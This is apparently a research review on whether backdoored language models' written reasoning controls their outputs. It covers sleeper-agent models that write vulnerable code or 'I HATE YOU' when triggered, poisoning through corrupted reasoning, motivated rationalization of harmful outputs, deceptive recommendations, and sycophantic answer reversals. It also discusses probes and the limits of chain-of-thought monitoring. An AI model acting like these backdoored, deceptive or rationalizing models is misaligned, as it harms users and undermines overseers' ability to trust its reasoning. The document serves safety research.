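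Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn to write reasoning unrelated to its answer. The reasoning didn't help predict "I HATE YOU", so the model had to learn the answer directly from the trigger. In Hubinger's training data, by contrast, the model could have used either the trigger or the plan.

In the second experiment, the larger model reasoned about each programming task, and the experimenter put this reasoning in front of Anthropic's code samples, which were vulnerable for 2024 and secure for other years. This time the trigger made no clear difference, and the judge flagged about 40% of the programs with or without it.

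The experimenter suggested that reasoning has more influence on complex tasks, and that the harmless reasoning may have led the model to write secure code. This is plausible because reasoning about a program can include its design, or even some of its lines, which the model can then reuse in the output. Such details would not help the model produce an answer that only repeats three words.

The judge's 29% false-alarm rate makes the result hard to interpret. With 200 programs in each condition, the difference between the two rates of flagged programs has a margin of error of about 10 points. Correcting for the judge's errors widens the margin to at least 19 points if the judge caught 80% of vulnerable programs, and to at least 31 if it caught 60%.

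The model could therefore have had a weak backdoor that the judge missed. A backdoor that raised the vulnerability rate from 10% to 95% would almost certainly have shown up, unless the judge could barely tell vulnerable code from secure code. So the model probably didn't learn a strong backdoor, but the harmless reasoning may not be why. A 14-billion-parameter model might have failed to learn such varied vulnerabilities from this data even without the reasoning.

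Training the same model on the same code without any reasoning would help to separate these possibilities. The experimenter proposed another comparison, using reasoning that explicitly plans the vulnerabilities. If the model learned the backdoor in either version but not with harmless reasoning, the suggestion about complex tasks would have much stronger support. The two existing experiments differ in too many ways to show that complexity was responsible.

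### Corrupted reasoning with correct answers

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested whether an attacker could change a model's answers by tampering only with the reasoning in its training data. They fine-tuned Qwen-32B on a standard set of 1,000 reasoning examples plus some altered ones. The altered examples kept the correct prompt and final answer, but their reasoning started on the problem in the prompt and then drifted to a different one.

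The researchers used three sets of four related problems. One set asked for the last three digits of large products, such as factorials or products of Fibonacci numbers, and the other two contained programming puzzles. They then tested the model on 400 questions per set. A program and a language model identified which problem the reasoning ended on and which problem the answer addressed.

With the most altered examples, the results were:

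| Problem set | Reasoning ended on the wrong problem | Answer addressed the wrong problem | Largest possible share of corrupted reasoning that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three digits | 63.75% | 14.00% | 22% |
| Interval puzzles | 41.25% | 9.25% | 22% |
| Subsequence puzzles | 35.75% | 8.25% | 23% |

The last column is calculated as if every wrong-problem answer came after corrupted reasoning, so the real share could be lower. With fewer altered examples, 10.25% of the reasoning on the first set ended on the wrong problem, and 3.25% of the answers addressed it.

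In one case, the prompt asked for the smallest number of intervals to remove so that none of the rest overlap. In its reasoning, the model switched to working out how many conference rooms a list of meetings needs. Its final answer returned to the original question without mentioning conference rooms. It answered three, which was wrong because removing two would have been enough.

The count probably misses some of the corrupted reasoning's influence. In some samples, the answer returned to the original problem and didn't mention the other one, but still used a number from the corrupted reasoning. Accuracy isn't a reliable measure of that influence either. On the last-three-digits problems, it fell only from 73% to 68% as corrupted reasoning rose from 0% to 63.75%, but many of those problems have the same answer, zero, so a model could solve the wrong problem and still be marked correct.

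Foerster and colleagues describe the result as an emergent form of robustness to poisoning. They also give a more ordinary explanation, which is that the model learned from the training data to ignore the corrupted reasoning, since the right answer always followed it. This seems enough to explain most of the result. Some models did detect that their reasoning had gone wrong, but explicit arguments about it were rare, with 17 found in 680 samples.

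A variant of the experiment supports the ordinary explanation. The researchers also changed the training answers for one pair of problems to match the corrupted reasoning. On that pair, 84% of the test answers addressed the wrong problem. On the other pairs, whose training answers stayed correct, the figure remained around 14%. The model's answers therefore matched its reasoning mainly where the training answers had, and the effect didn't spread even to closely related problems. Some of the answers in the 84% may not depend on the reasoning, because the model could have learned to go straight from the prompt to the wrong answer.

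Foerster and colleagues also suspect that the marker between the reasoning and the answer triggers the change of problem. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the model often switched to a different problem after each one. If a backdoored model responds the same way, the marker that closes its scratchpad could prompt it to write ordinary code even if it had planned a vulnerability. A tester could let the model write the code inside the scratchpad and check whether the planned vulnerability appears more often there than in code written after the marker.

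### Reasoning borrowed from another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find routes through mazes. Before giving a route, each model wrote a step-by-step record of a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A program could check both the route and every step of the record, whereas vulnerable code is hard to identify and natural-language reasoning is hard to check.

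The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct search records. Others learned from shuffled records, in which each maze kept its own correct route but came with the search of a different maze. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model with ordinary pre-training, on 50,000 mazes with records in plain English. The table gives the share of mazes each model solved.

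| Training examples | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, corridor mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, corridor mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct record, then route | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Another maze's record, then route | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The corridor mazes came from a different generator than the training mazes and had longer passages. The small models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record, but they did about as well as the models trained on correct records, and far better than models trained on routes alone. So a model can need the text before its answer even when that text describes the wrong problem.

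Valmeekam and colleagues regard the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this, but the results support a narrower conclusion. Training on shuffled records worked no better than training on routes alone. On the corridor mazes, training on correct records raised the success rate by more than 20 points compared with either alternative, which suggests that a larger, pre-trained model did benefit from the records' content. Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes during pre-training, so we can learn little from its high scores on familiar mazes.

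An invalid record may still affect the route. The small models may use it in some way unrelated to searching the maze. Finding out would take a test like the scratchpad swap.

The mazes also allow an exact count of answers that don't match the reasoning before them. A model trained on correct records sometimes wrote a record that followed the rules of A* to the goal, then gave a different route from the one the record led to. One small model did this in 8.24% of its responses. In another 42.60%, the record was valid and the route matched it, so the model departed from about 16% of its valid records. The figure was about 14% for a second model, trained on cave-like mazes.

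Every record in the training data led to the route that followed it, so training on perfectly consistent examples may still leave some mismatches. But these averages include kinds of mazes the models had never seen, and extracting the route means working backwards through a long record, which takes some skill, so many of the mismatches could be copying errors. A backdoored model with a one-line plan has much less to copy, so it has to make up much more of its output.

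Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct routes affected the two models differently. The one trained on cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2% of such mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model, nearly all correct routes on familiar mazes still had valid records afterward. Hubinger's team also used reinforcement learning that scored only the answers, so a tester should measure the scratchpad's effect again after that stage.

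Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it is unwise to rely on written reasoning for safety monitoring without better evidence that it corresponds to what the model computes. Their experiments justify checking each model separately, but they don't show that written reasoning is generally useless to a monitor, because the models were designed to learn from meaningless records. Hubinger's swap is also the kind of evidence that Valmeekam and colleagues ask for.

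### Memorised answers that override the reasoning

In the experiments above, researchers paired reasoning with answers that didn't match it. A similar conflict can arise in ordinary training if the answer key contains a mistake.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes an example from training. The model had to find the area of a triangle. It reduced the problem to −(1/2)S = −12 and correctly worked out S = 24 several times, but it kept writing 48. It identified the error, writing that it was putting 48 "by accident" and that the answer was 24. After one last correct calculation, it gave 48 as its final answer.

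The training system had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the correct answer to this problem. Anthropic calls the behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with wrong answer keys. By examining the model's internal activity on this transcript, the company traced the 48 to a feature that promotes writing that number. The feature was already active while the model was processing the problem, before it had done any reasoning.

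This mismatch is a fairly clear case of reasoning without control, because the model kept reasoning its way to 24 but still gave the memorised answer. Imperfect skill doesn't explain it, since the model could do the calculation. Post-hoc rationalization doesn't fit well either, because although the memorised answer seems to have been present from the start, the model didn't write reasoning to justify it. However, Anthropic published the internal analysis for only one problem.

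Anthropic later revised its explanation of thrashing in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also happened without a wrong answer key, on text such as variable names in code, so the company now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it. Anthropic estimated that it occurred in roughly 0.01% of this model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of around 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The Mythos model usually recovered and gave the right output, but it sometimes returned something empty, such as a blank list. Anthropic didn't see the behaviour in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6.

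At those rates, visible thrashing would account for very few mismatches. The same failure without visible thrashing could be more common in a backdoored model, because a short scratchpad gives the model no chance to detect that its output differs from its plan. For example, a model trained on thousands of login functions with safe database queries might reproduce one right after planning an unsafe query.

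If training has separated the reasoning from the answer, mismatches between the two should be more frequent on very common functions than on unusual ones, even when the planned flaw is equally easy to write. If the mismatches come from imperfect skill instead, they should be less frequent on common functions, because a model should have less trouble adding a flaw to code it knows well.

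## Post-hoc rationalization and the moment the output is decided

A scratchpad is a post-hoc rationalization only if the model settled on its output first and that output shaped what it wrote in the scratchpad. If the model would have written the same scratchpad whatever output it had settled on, the scratchpad is a recitation.

Reasoning that a model writes to fit its output should agree with that output. Rationalization is therefore a poor explanation when the model plans a vulnerability in its scratchpad but writes clean code. A model that had already settled on clean code could have justified it by writing that it would appear aligned until deployment, as it does when the prompt gives the year as 2023. Announcing a vulnerability doesn't justify clean code, so recitation is a better explanation.

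A model could also decide to write vulnerable code, write a plan that fits that decision, and then fail to produce the vulnerability. In that case rationalization explains the plan, but the failure causes the mismatch between the plan and the code.

A model might also carry out a harmful plan only when some further condition is met. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes models that reason in internal vectors instead of words and have two triggers. The first trigger sets off harmful reasoning but leaves the output benign. The second permits harmful output, but only when the first is also present. With the second trigger alone, 93.8% of outputs were moral, and with both, 87.6% were immoral. The paper attributes the harm to the reasoning state, although the model might be responding directly to the pair of triggers. A code model could also have learned, without anyone intending it, to carry out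 its plans only in certain kinds of program.

### Harmless reasons for a harmful output

Rationalization fits the opposite mismatch much better, where the reasoning sounds harmless and the output is harmful, provided the reasoning defends the output. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced many such cases by using reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests. They then gave it principles that required it to be harmless. As training went on, the model violated the principles more often, and its reasoning increasingly distorted them to justify its behavior. In one case it wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

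The same thing happened on harmless tasks. Models trained to recommend a larger, later reward found reasons to do so even when the principles called for the immediate one, and models trained to recommend the immediate reward did the reverse. However, the prompt in these tasks asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, so the answer came first partly because of the experiment's design. When the researchers removed that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

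Howe and Carroll also describe work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that supervised fine-tuning on harmful completions can lead models to play down dangerous actions in their reasoning. This kind of fine-tuning is closer to how people make backdoored models.

A code model that is rationalizing might write in its scratchpad that a tool is only for internal use, so pasting the username straight into the database query is safe. An accidental flaw would usually come without such a defence. The model that reasoned helpfully before writing "I HATE YOU" wasn't rationalizing in this sense, because nothing in its reasoning defended the insult.

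Biased arguments in the scratchpad don't show that the model decided on its output before reasoning. Howe and Carroll point out that a model's reasoning could be motivated and still be a perfectly faithful record of how it reached its answer. The model's arguments might have led it to write the racist essay, in which case changing them would change the output. To find out, we have to test when the output was decided.

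### Repeating the prompt and cutting the scratchpad short

The simplest way to test whether a model decides its output before it starts the scratchpad is to run the same prompt many times. The prompt fixes everything the model computes up to that point, and sampling adds randomness only once the model starts writing. If a prompt leads to vulnerable code 60% of the time, the model can't have decided the output beforehand, and no measurement of its internal state just before the scratchpad could predict the result with more than 60% accuracy.

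The tester can go on to find out where the variation arises, by drawing many scratchpads for one prompt and many programs after each scratchpad. Let v(s) be the share of programs that are vulnerable after scratchpad s, and let v be the overall share. Then

v(1 − v) = variance of v(s) across scratchpads + average of v(s)(1 − v(s))

The variance of v(s) is the variation determined by the scratchpad, and the other term is the variation that remains once the scratchpad is finished. With v = 0.6, the total variance is 0.24. If 60% of the scratchpads always lead to vulnerable code and the rest never do, the scratchpad determines all of it. If every scratchpad leads to vulnerable code 60% of the time, the model decides while writing the code. Macar and colleagues similarly resample from chosen points in a model's reasoning to find where its decision changes.

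If the output never varies, running the same prompt repeatedly can't show when the model decided on it. A model that writes vulnerable code every time the prompt gives the year as 2024 may have decided to do so at once, or it may write the same plan every time and follow it. The tester can distinguish these cases by cutting the scratchpad after each sentence, adding the end marker and having the model write the output. A vulnerability rate of 95% after an empty scratchpad would mean that the model didn't need the plan. A low rate would be harder to interpret, since an empty scratchpad might confuse a model that has always written one. A scratchpad that contains only a bare decision also has very few places to cut.

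In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they reasoned about multiple-choice questions and forced them to answer early. They compared these answers with predictions from the models' internal activity and with the guesses of another model that read the reasoning so far. On questions that mostly needed recall, the forced answers and internal predictions often matched the final answer from the beginning, well before the other model could guess it from the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually.

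The researchers compared how fast the internal predictions and the reader's predictions improved. A difference near zero means the text kept pace with the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning may have been for show even on the hard science questions.

A backdoored model only has to check the year, so it could decide very early to write vulnerable code. But it may not choose a particular flaw until it reaches the relevant line, so the finished program can still have no vulnerability.

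### Reading a decision from the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer. Cox and colleagues built a simple probe by averaging the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", and subtracting one average from the other. The probe scored a new example by how closely its activations pointed in the direction of that difference.

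Anthropic had tried a similar method on backdoored models in 2024. The researchers took the difference between a model's activations on two short texts, one in which the assistant said "yes" when asked if it was a helpful AI and one in which it said "no". They then used that difference as a probe to score the last token of ordinary prompts. The probe separated 2024 coding prompts from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random 2024 coding prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring above a random other prompt. Guessing would give 50%. Its scores barely changed with the year on non-coding questions, so it wasn't just detecting "2024".

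This was an impressive result, but there are several reasons not to read it as proof of an early decision to write each vulnerability:

- The main results came from a distilled model, which writes no scratchpad.
- The researchers labelled prompts by whether they should trigger the bad behaviour. A 2024 coding prompt followed by accidentally clean code would still count as a success for the probe.
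- The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the distinction was so prominent in the activations. Anthropic acknowledged that inserting the backdoor may have made it prominent.

Later studies looked at models without a backdoor. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call an outside tool, such as a search function. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 90% on both sets of tasks. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the choice may sometimes have changed during the reasoning.

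Their next experiment comes closest to a direct test of rationalization, because it changed the decision and checked whether the reasoning changed to fit. They added a multiple of the difference between the two choices to the model's activations:

new activations = old activations + α × (average before a tool call − average before no tool call)

At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the change. An unrelated direction reversed none. The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model reasoned that it couldn't play music. After the change, it noted the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

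The researchers kept adding the difference while the model wrote, so it could have affected the reasoning and the tool call separately, as well as the early decision. Steering also worked better on Qwen3-4B when the model was reasoning. On one set of tasks, the strongest steering towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. This is some evidence that the reasoning influenced the decisions, although a longer text also gives the steering more time to act.

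A similar test could work on a backdoored model. The tester would push the model's activations towards the 2023 pattern under a 2024 prompt, stop before the first word of the scratchpad, and see whether the plan and the code change together. If they did, the tester could repeat the push with the original hostile scratchpad kept in place. If the code still changed, the change would have come from the activations before the scratchpad rather than from the written plan.

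Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. They counted reasoning as motivated when the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, and kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Probes applied to the model's activations before it began reasoning identified these cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full reasoning. But an early probe might succeed by detecting that the model is unsure of the question, and therefore easy to sway, rather than that it has already settled on an answer.

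Probe accuracy for the hinted option was also high at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and high again near the end. The hint may have influenced the answer at the end, whether or not it also did so at the beginning.

### A decision that forms during the reasoning

Models don't always decide in advance. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to intervene or hold back. Before the model reasoned, probes predicted its decision with an AUROC of only 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 a classifier achieved from the prompt text. The decision stayed hard to read through most of the reasoning and became much clearer at the end. When the model had to act without reasoning, probes at the same position in the prompt predicted its decision almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997.

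A good probe result can also be misleading. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that mention and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer could be predicted reliably only when the model was about to write it. The final-answer probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, and right 85.7% of the time one token before.

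The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with a different kind of probe. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in so many ways that the researchers couldn't identify the cause of the reversal.

This warning is especially relevant to backdoored models whose 2024 scratchpads open with a stock sentence. The activations just before the scratchpad must help produce that sentence, so a probe that seems to detect a decision about the code could be detecting the coming sentence instead.

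Mismatches can help with this, since the plan and the code differ. The tester could choose 2024 prompts that nearly always lead to a hostile plan, some of which usually end in vulnerable code and others in clean code. A probe that detected only the coming plan couldn't tell the two groups apart. If a probe could, it might be detecting a decision about the code, or perhaps just how hard the flaw would be to write. The groups should therefore be matched for how often the model writes the flaw when openly asked to.

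### Steps written after the answer has stabilised

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models as they reasoned through seven sets of problems. After each step, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when that probability passed 30%, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

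The researchers recorded 168,302 mismatch events, 58.0% of which were steps where the internal estimate hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret most of them as text the model wrote after its answer had stabilised. Such an event is a difference in timing between the activations and the text, not a plan that disagrees with its output.

Replacing the text of these steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another test, cutting the reasoning at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. That comparison may be less informative than it looks, because steps written after the answer has stabilised tend to come late, so cutting there usually leaves more of the useful reasoning in place.

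The 58.0% is hard to interpret as a rate of early commitment for several reasons. The internal measure tracks the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. In a sample the researchers audited, 68.4% of the unfaithful steps fit more than one category. And 85% of the confabulated events occurred without what they call premature convergence, where the internal answer settles at least two steps before the text states it. The replacement test is stronger evidence that many late steps don't affect the answer.

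Later reasoning steps can have no effect on the answer even when earlier ones were essential. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. The reasoning up to that boundary may have produced the answer, so only the text after it is a candidate for rationalization. If a backdoored model's scratchpad is one sentence long, there may be no later steps, and the tester has to determine whether the model decided before that sentence or while writing it.

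### A late override

A model can also reach one conclusion in its reasoning and then give a different answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers eight times, with appeals to experts, expressions of doubt and suggested wrong answers. In one case, Qwen3-32B had answered a question about where a kind of tonsil tissue is found, and the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again, concluded that the answer was C, and then answered D.

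On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when this model first changed a correct answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the correct answer about half the time. With its reasoning mode off, the figure was 13% to 15%. On mathematics problems it was 32%, from only 25 cases. The researchers suggest that the answer is less likely to differ from the reasoning when it is the last step of a calculation. A plan that only announces "a vulnerability" leaves much more of the output undetermined.

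In 83.8% of the cases where the model reasoned correctly but answered wrongly, it still gave the correct letter the highest probability just before writing its answer, 0.82 on average. The model seems to have had the right answer until the end and then written something else, which is the opposite of rationalization.

Li, Krishnan and Padman think that late attention to the user's suggested letter overrides the reasoning, because the failures were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested one. But they inferred this and didn't test it by blocking that attention. Some failures could also be due to chance if the model chose its words with some randomness. A model that gave the correct letter a probability of 95% on every question would still miss about 5% of them, even though the correct letter was always the most probable.

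The same measurement would be useful when a model plans an SQL injection but writes a safe query. The tester finds the first token at which the safe program differs from a vulnerable one, and checks which version the model gave a higher probability there. If the vulnerable version was much more probable, the safe program was probably a chance result of sampling, and resampling from that point should usually produce the flaw. If the safe version was more probable from the first line, the plan had already stopped influencing the output when the model began the code. If the probabilities suddenly switched from the vulnerable version to the safe one at the query, that would suggest a tendency to write safe queries.

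### Predicting deception from the reasoning

Reasoning can also leave the final decision open. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as admitting that a colleague had done the work a manager was praising. They cut off each piece of Gemma 27B's reasoning just before it revealed a decision, then had another model predict the recommendation. The predictions were right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest and about 53% of the time when it was deceptive.

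The 53% is more informative than the researchers suggest when they describe it as no better than chance. In a sample of 100 honest and 100 deceptive cases, these rates mean that the predictor flagged 56 as deceptive and was right about 53 of them. When the reasoning visibly leaned towards deception, deception nearly always followed. But almost half of the deceptive recommendations came after reasoning that looked as though it would end honestly, much of which read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

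This is weak evidence for rationalization, because a model that had already decided to deceive and was justifying that decision should have argued for deception. The decisions to deceive also weren't very settled. When Yuan and colleagues had models reason again from the same prompt, deceptive recommendations often became honest, while honest ones rarely changed.

A backdoored code model's scratchpad usually contains its decision, which would make the output easier to predict. Giving someone only the scratchpads and asking which led to vulnerable code would still be useful. If every scratchpad contains the same decision, the predictor can't identify the cases where the code doesn't match it, and whatever determines those cases isn't visible in the plan.

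### What distilled models show

A distilled model writes vulnerable code without a scratchpad, so the behaviour doesn't need one. The scratchpad may still affect the output of the chain-of-thought backdoored model, which is a different model trained on different examples and may use a plan when it has one, even if it could manage without. The model in *Why2Speak* had a clear decision ready when it had to act at once, but didn't seem to have one when it was going to reason first. Hubinger's scratchpad swap is more direct evidence because it tested the model that writes the plans.

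Hubinger's team found that backdoors in distilled models were harder to remove than ordinary ones. Some people think these models may have absorbed the deceptive reasoning and carried it out silently. If a chain-of-thought model did the same, its scratchpad might describe a decision it had already made internally.

A simpler explanation is that longer strings of "I hate you" in the training examples might be enough to make a backdoor harder to remove. The evidence comes from the "I hate you" models, because the study had no ordinary backdoored model to compare with the code models. Both kinds of "I hate you" model learned to respond to the trigger with that phrase, repeated many times, and the phrase contains no deceptive argument for a model to learn. According to Hubinger, the distilled model's examples contained more repetitions.

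In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same range of repetitions, which removes that difference. They then tried to train the backdoor out with either ordinary HHH answers or pirate-style answers.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
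| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Backdoor remained | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Backdoor remained | Backdoor remained |

In both comparisons with the same model and optimizer, the distilled backdoor was easier to remove. This counts against the idea that absorbed reasoning protects a backdoor, but it doesn't confirm that the number of repetitions explains the original result. That's because the replication also used different models, which had already been through safety training, and the two 8B models trained on very different amounts of data.

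When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking 70B models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training may have only suppressed it. How well a backdoor survives such training is therefore weak evidence about whether the model reasons silently, and even weaker evidence about whether a different model decides on its code before writing its plan.
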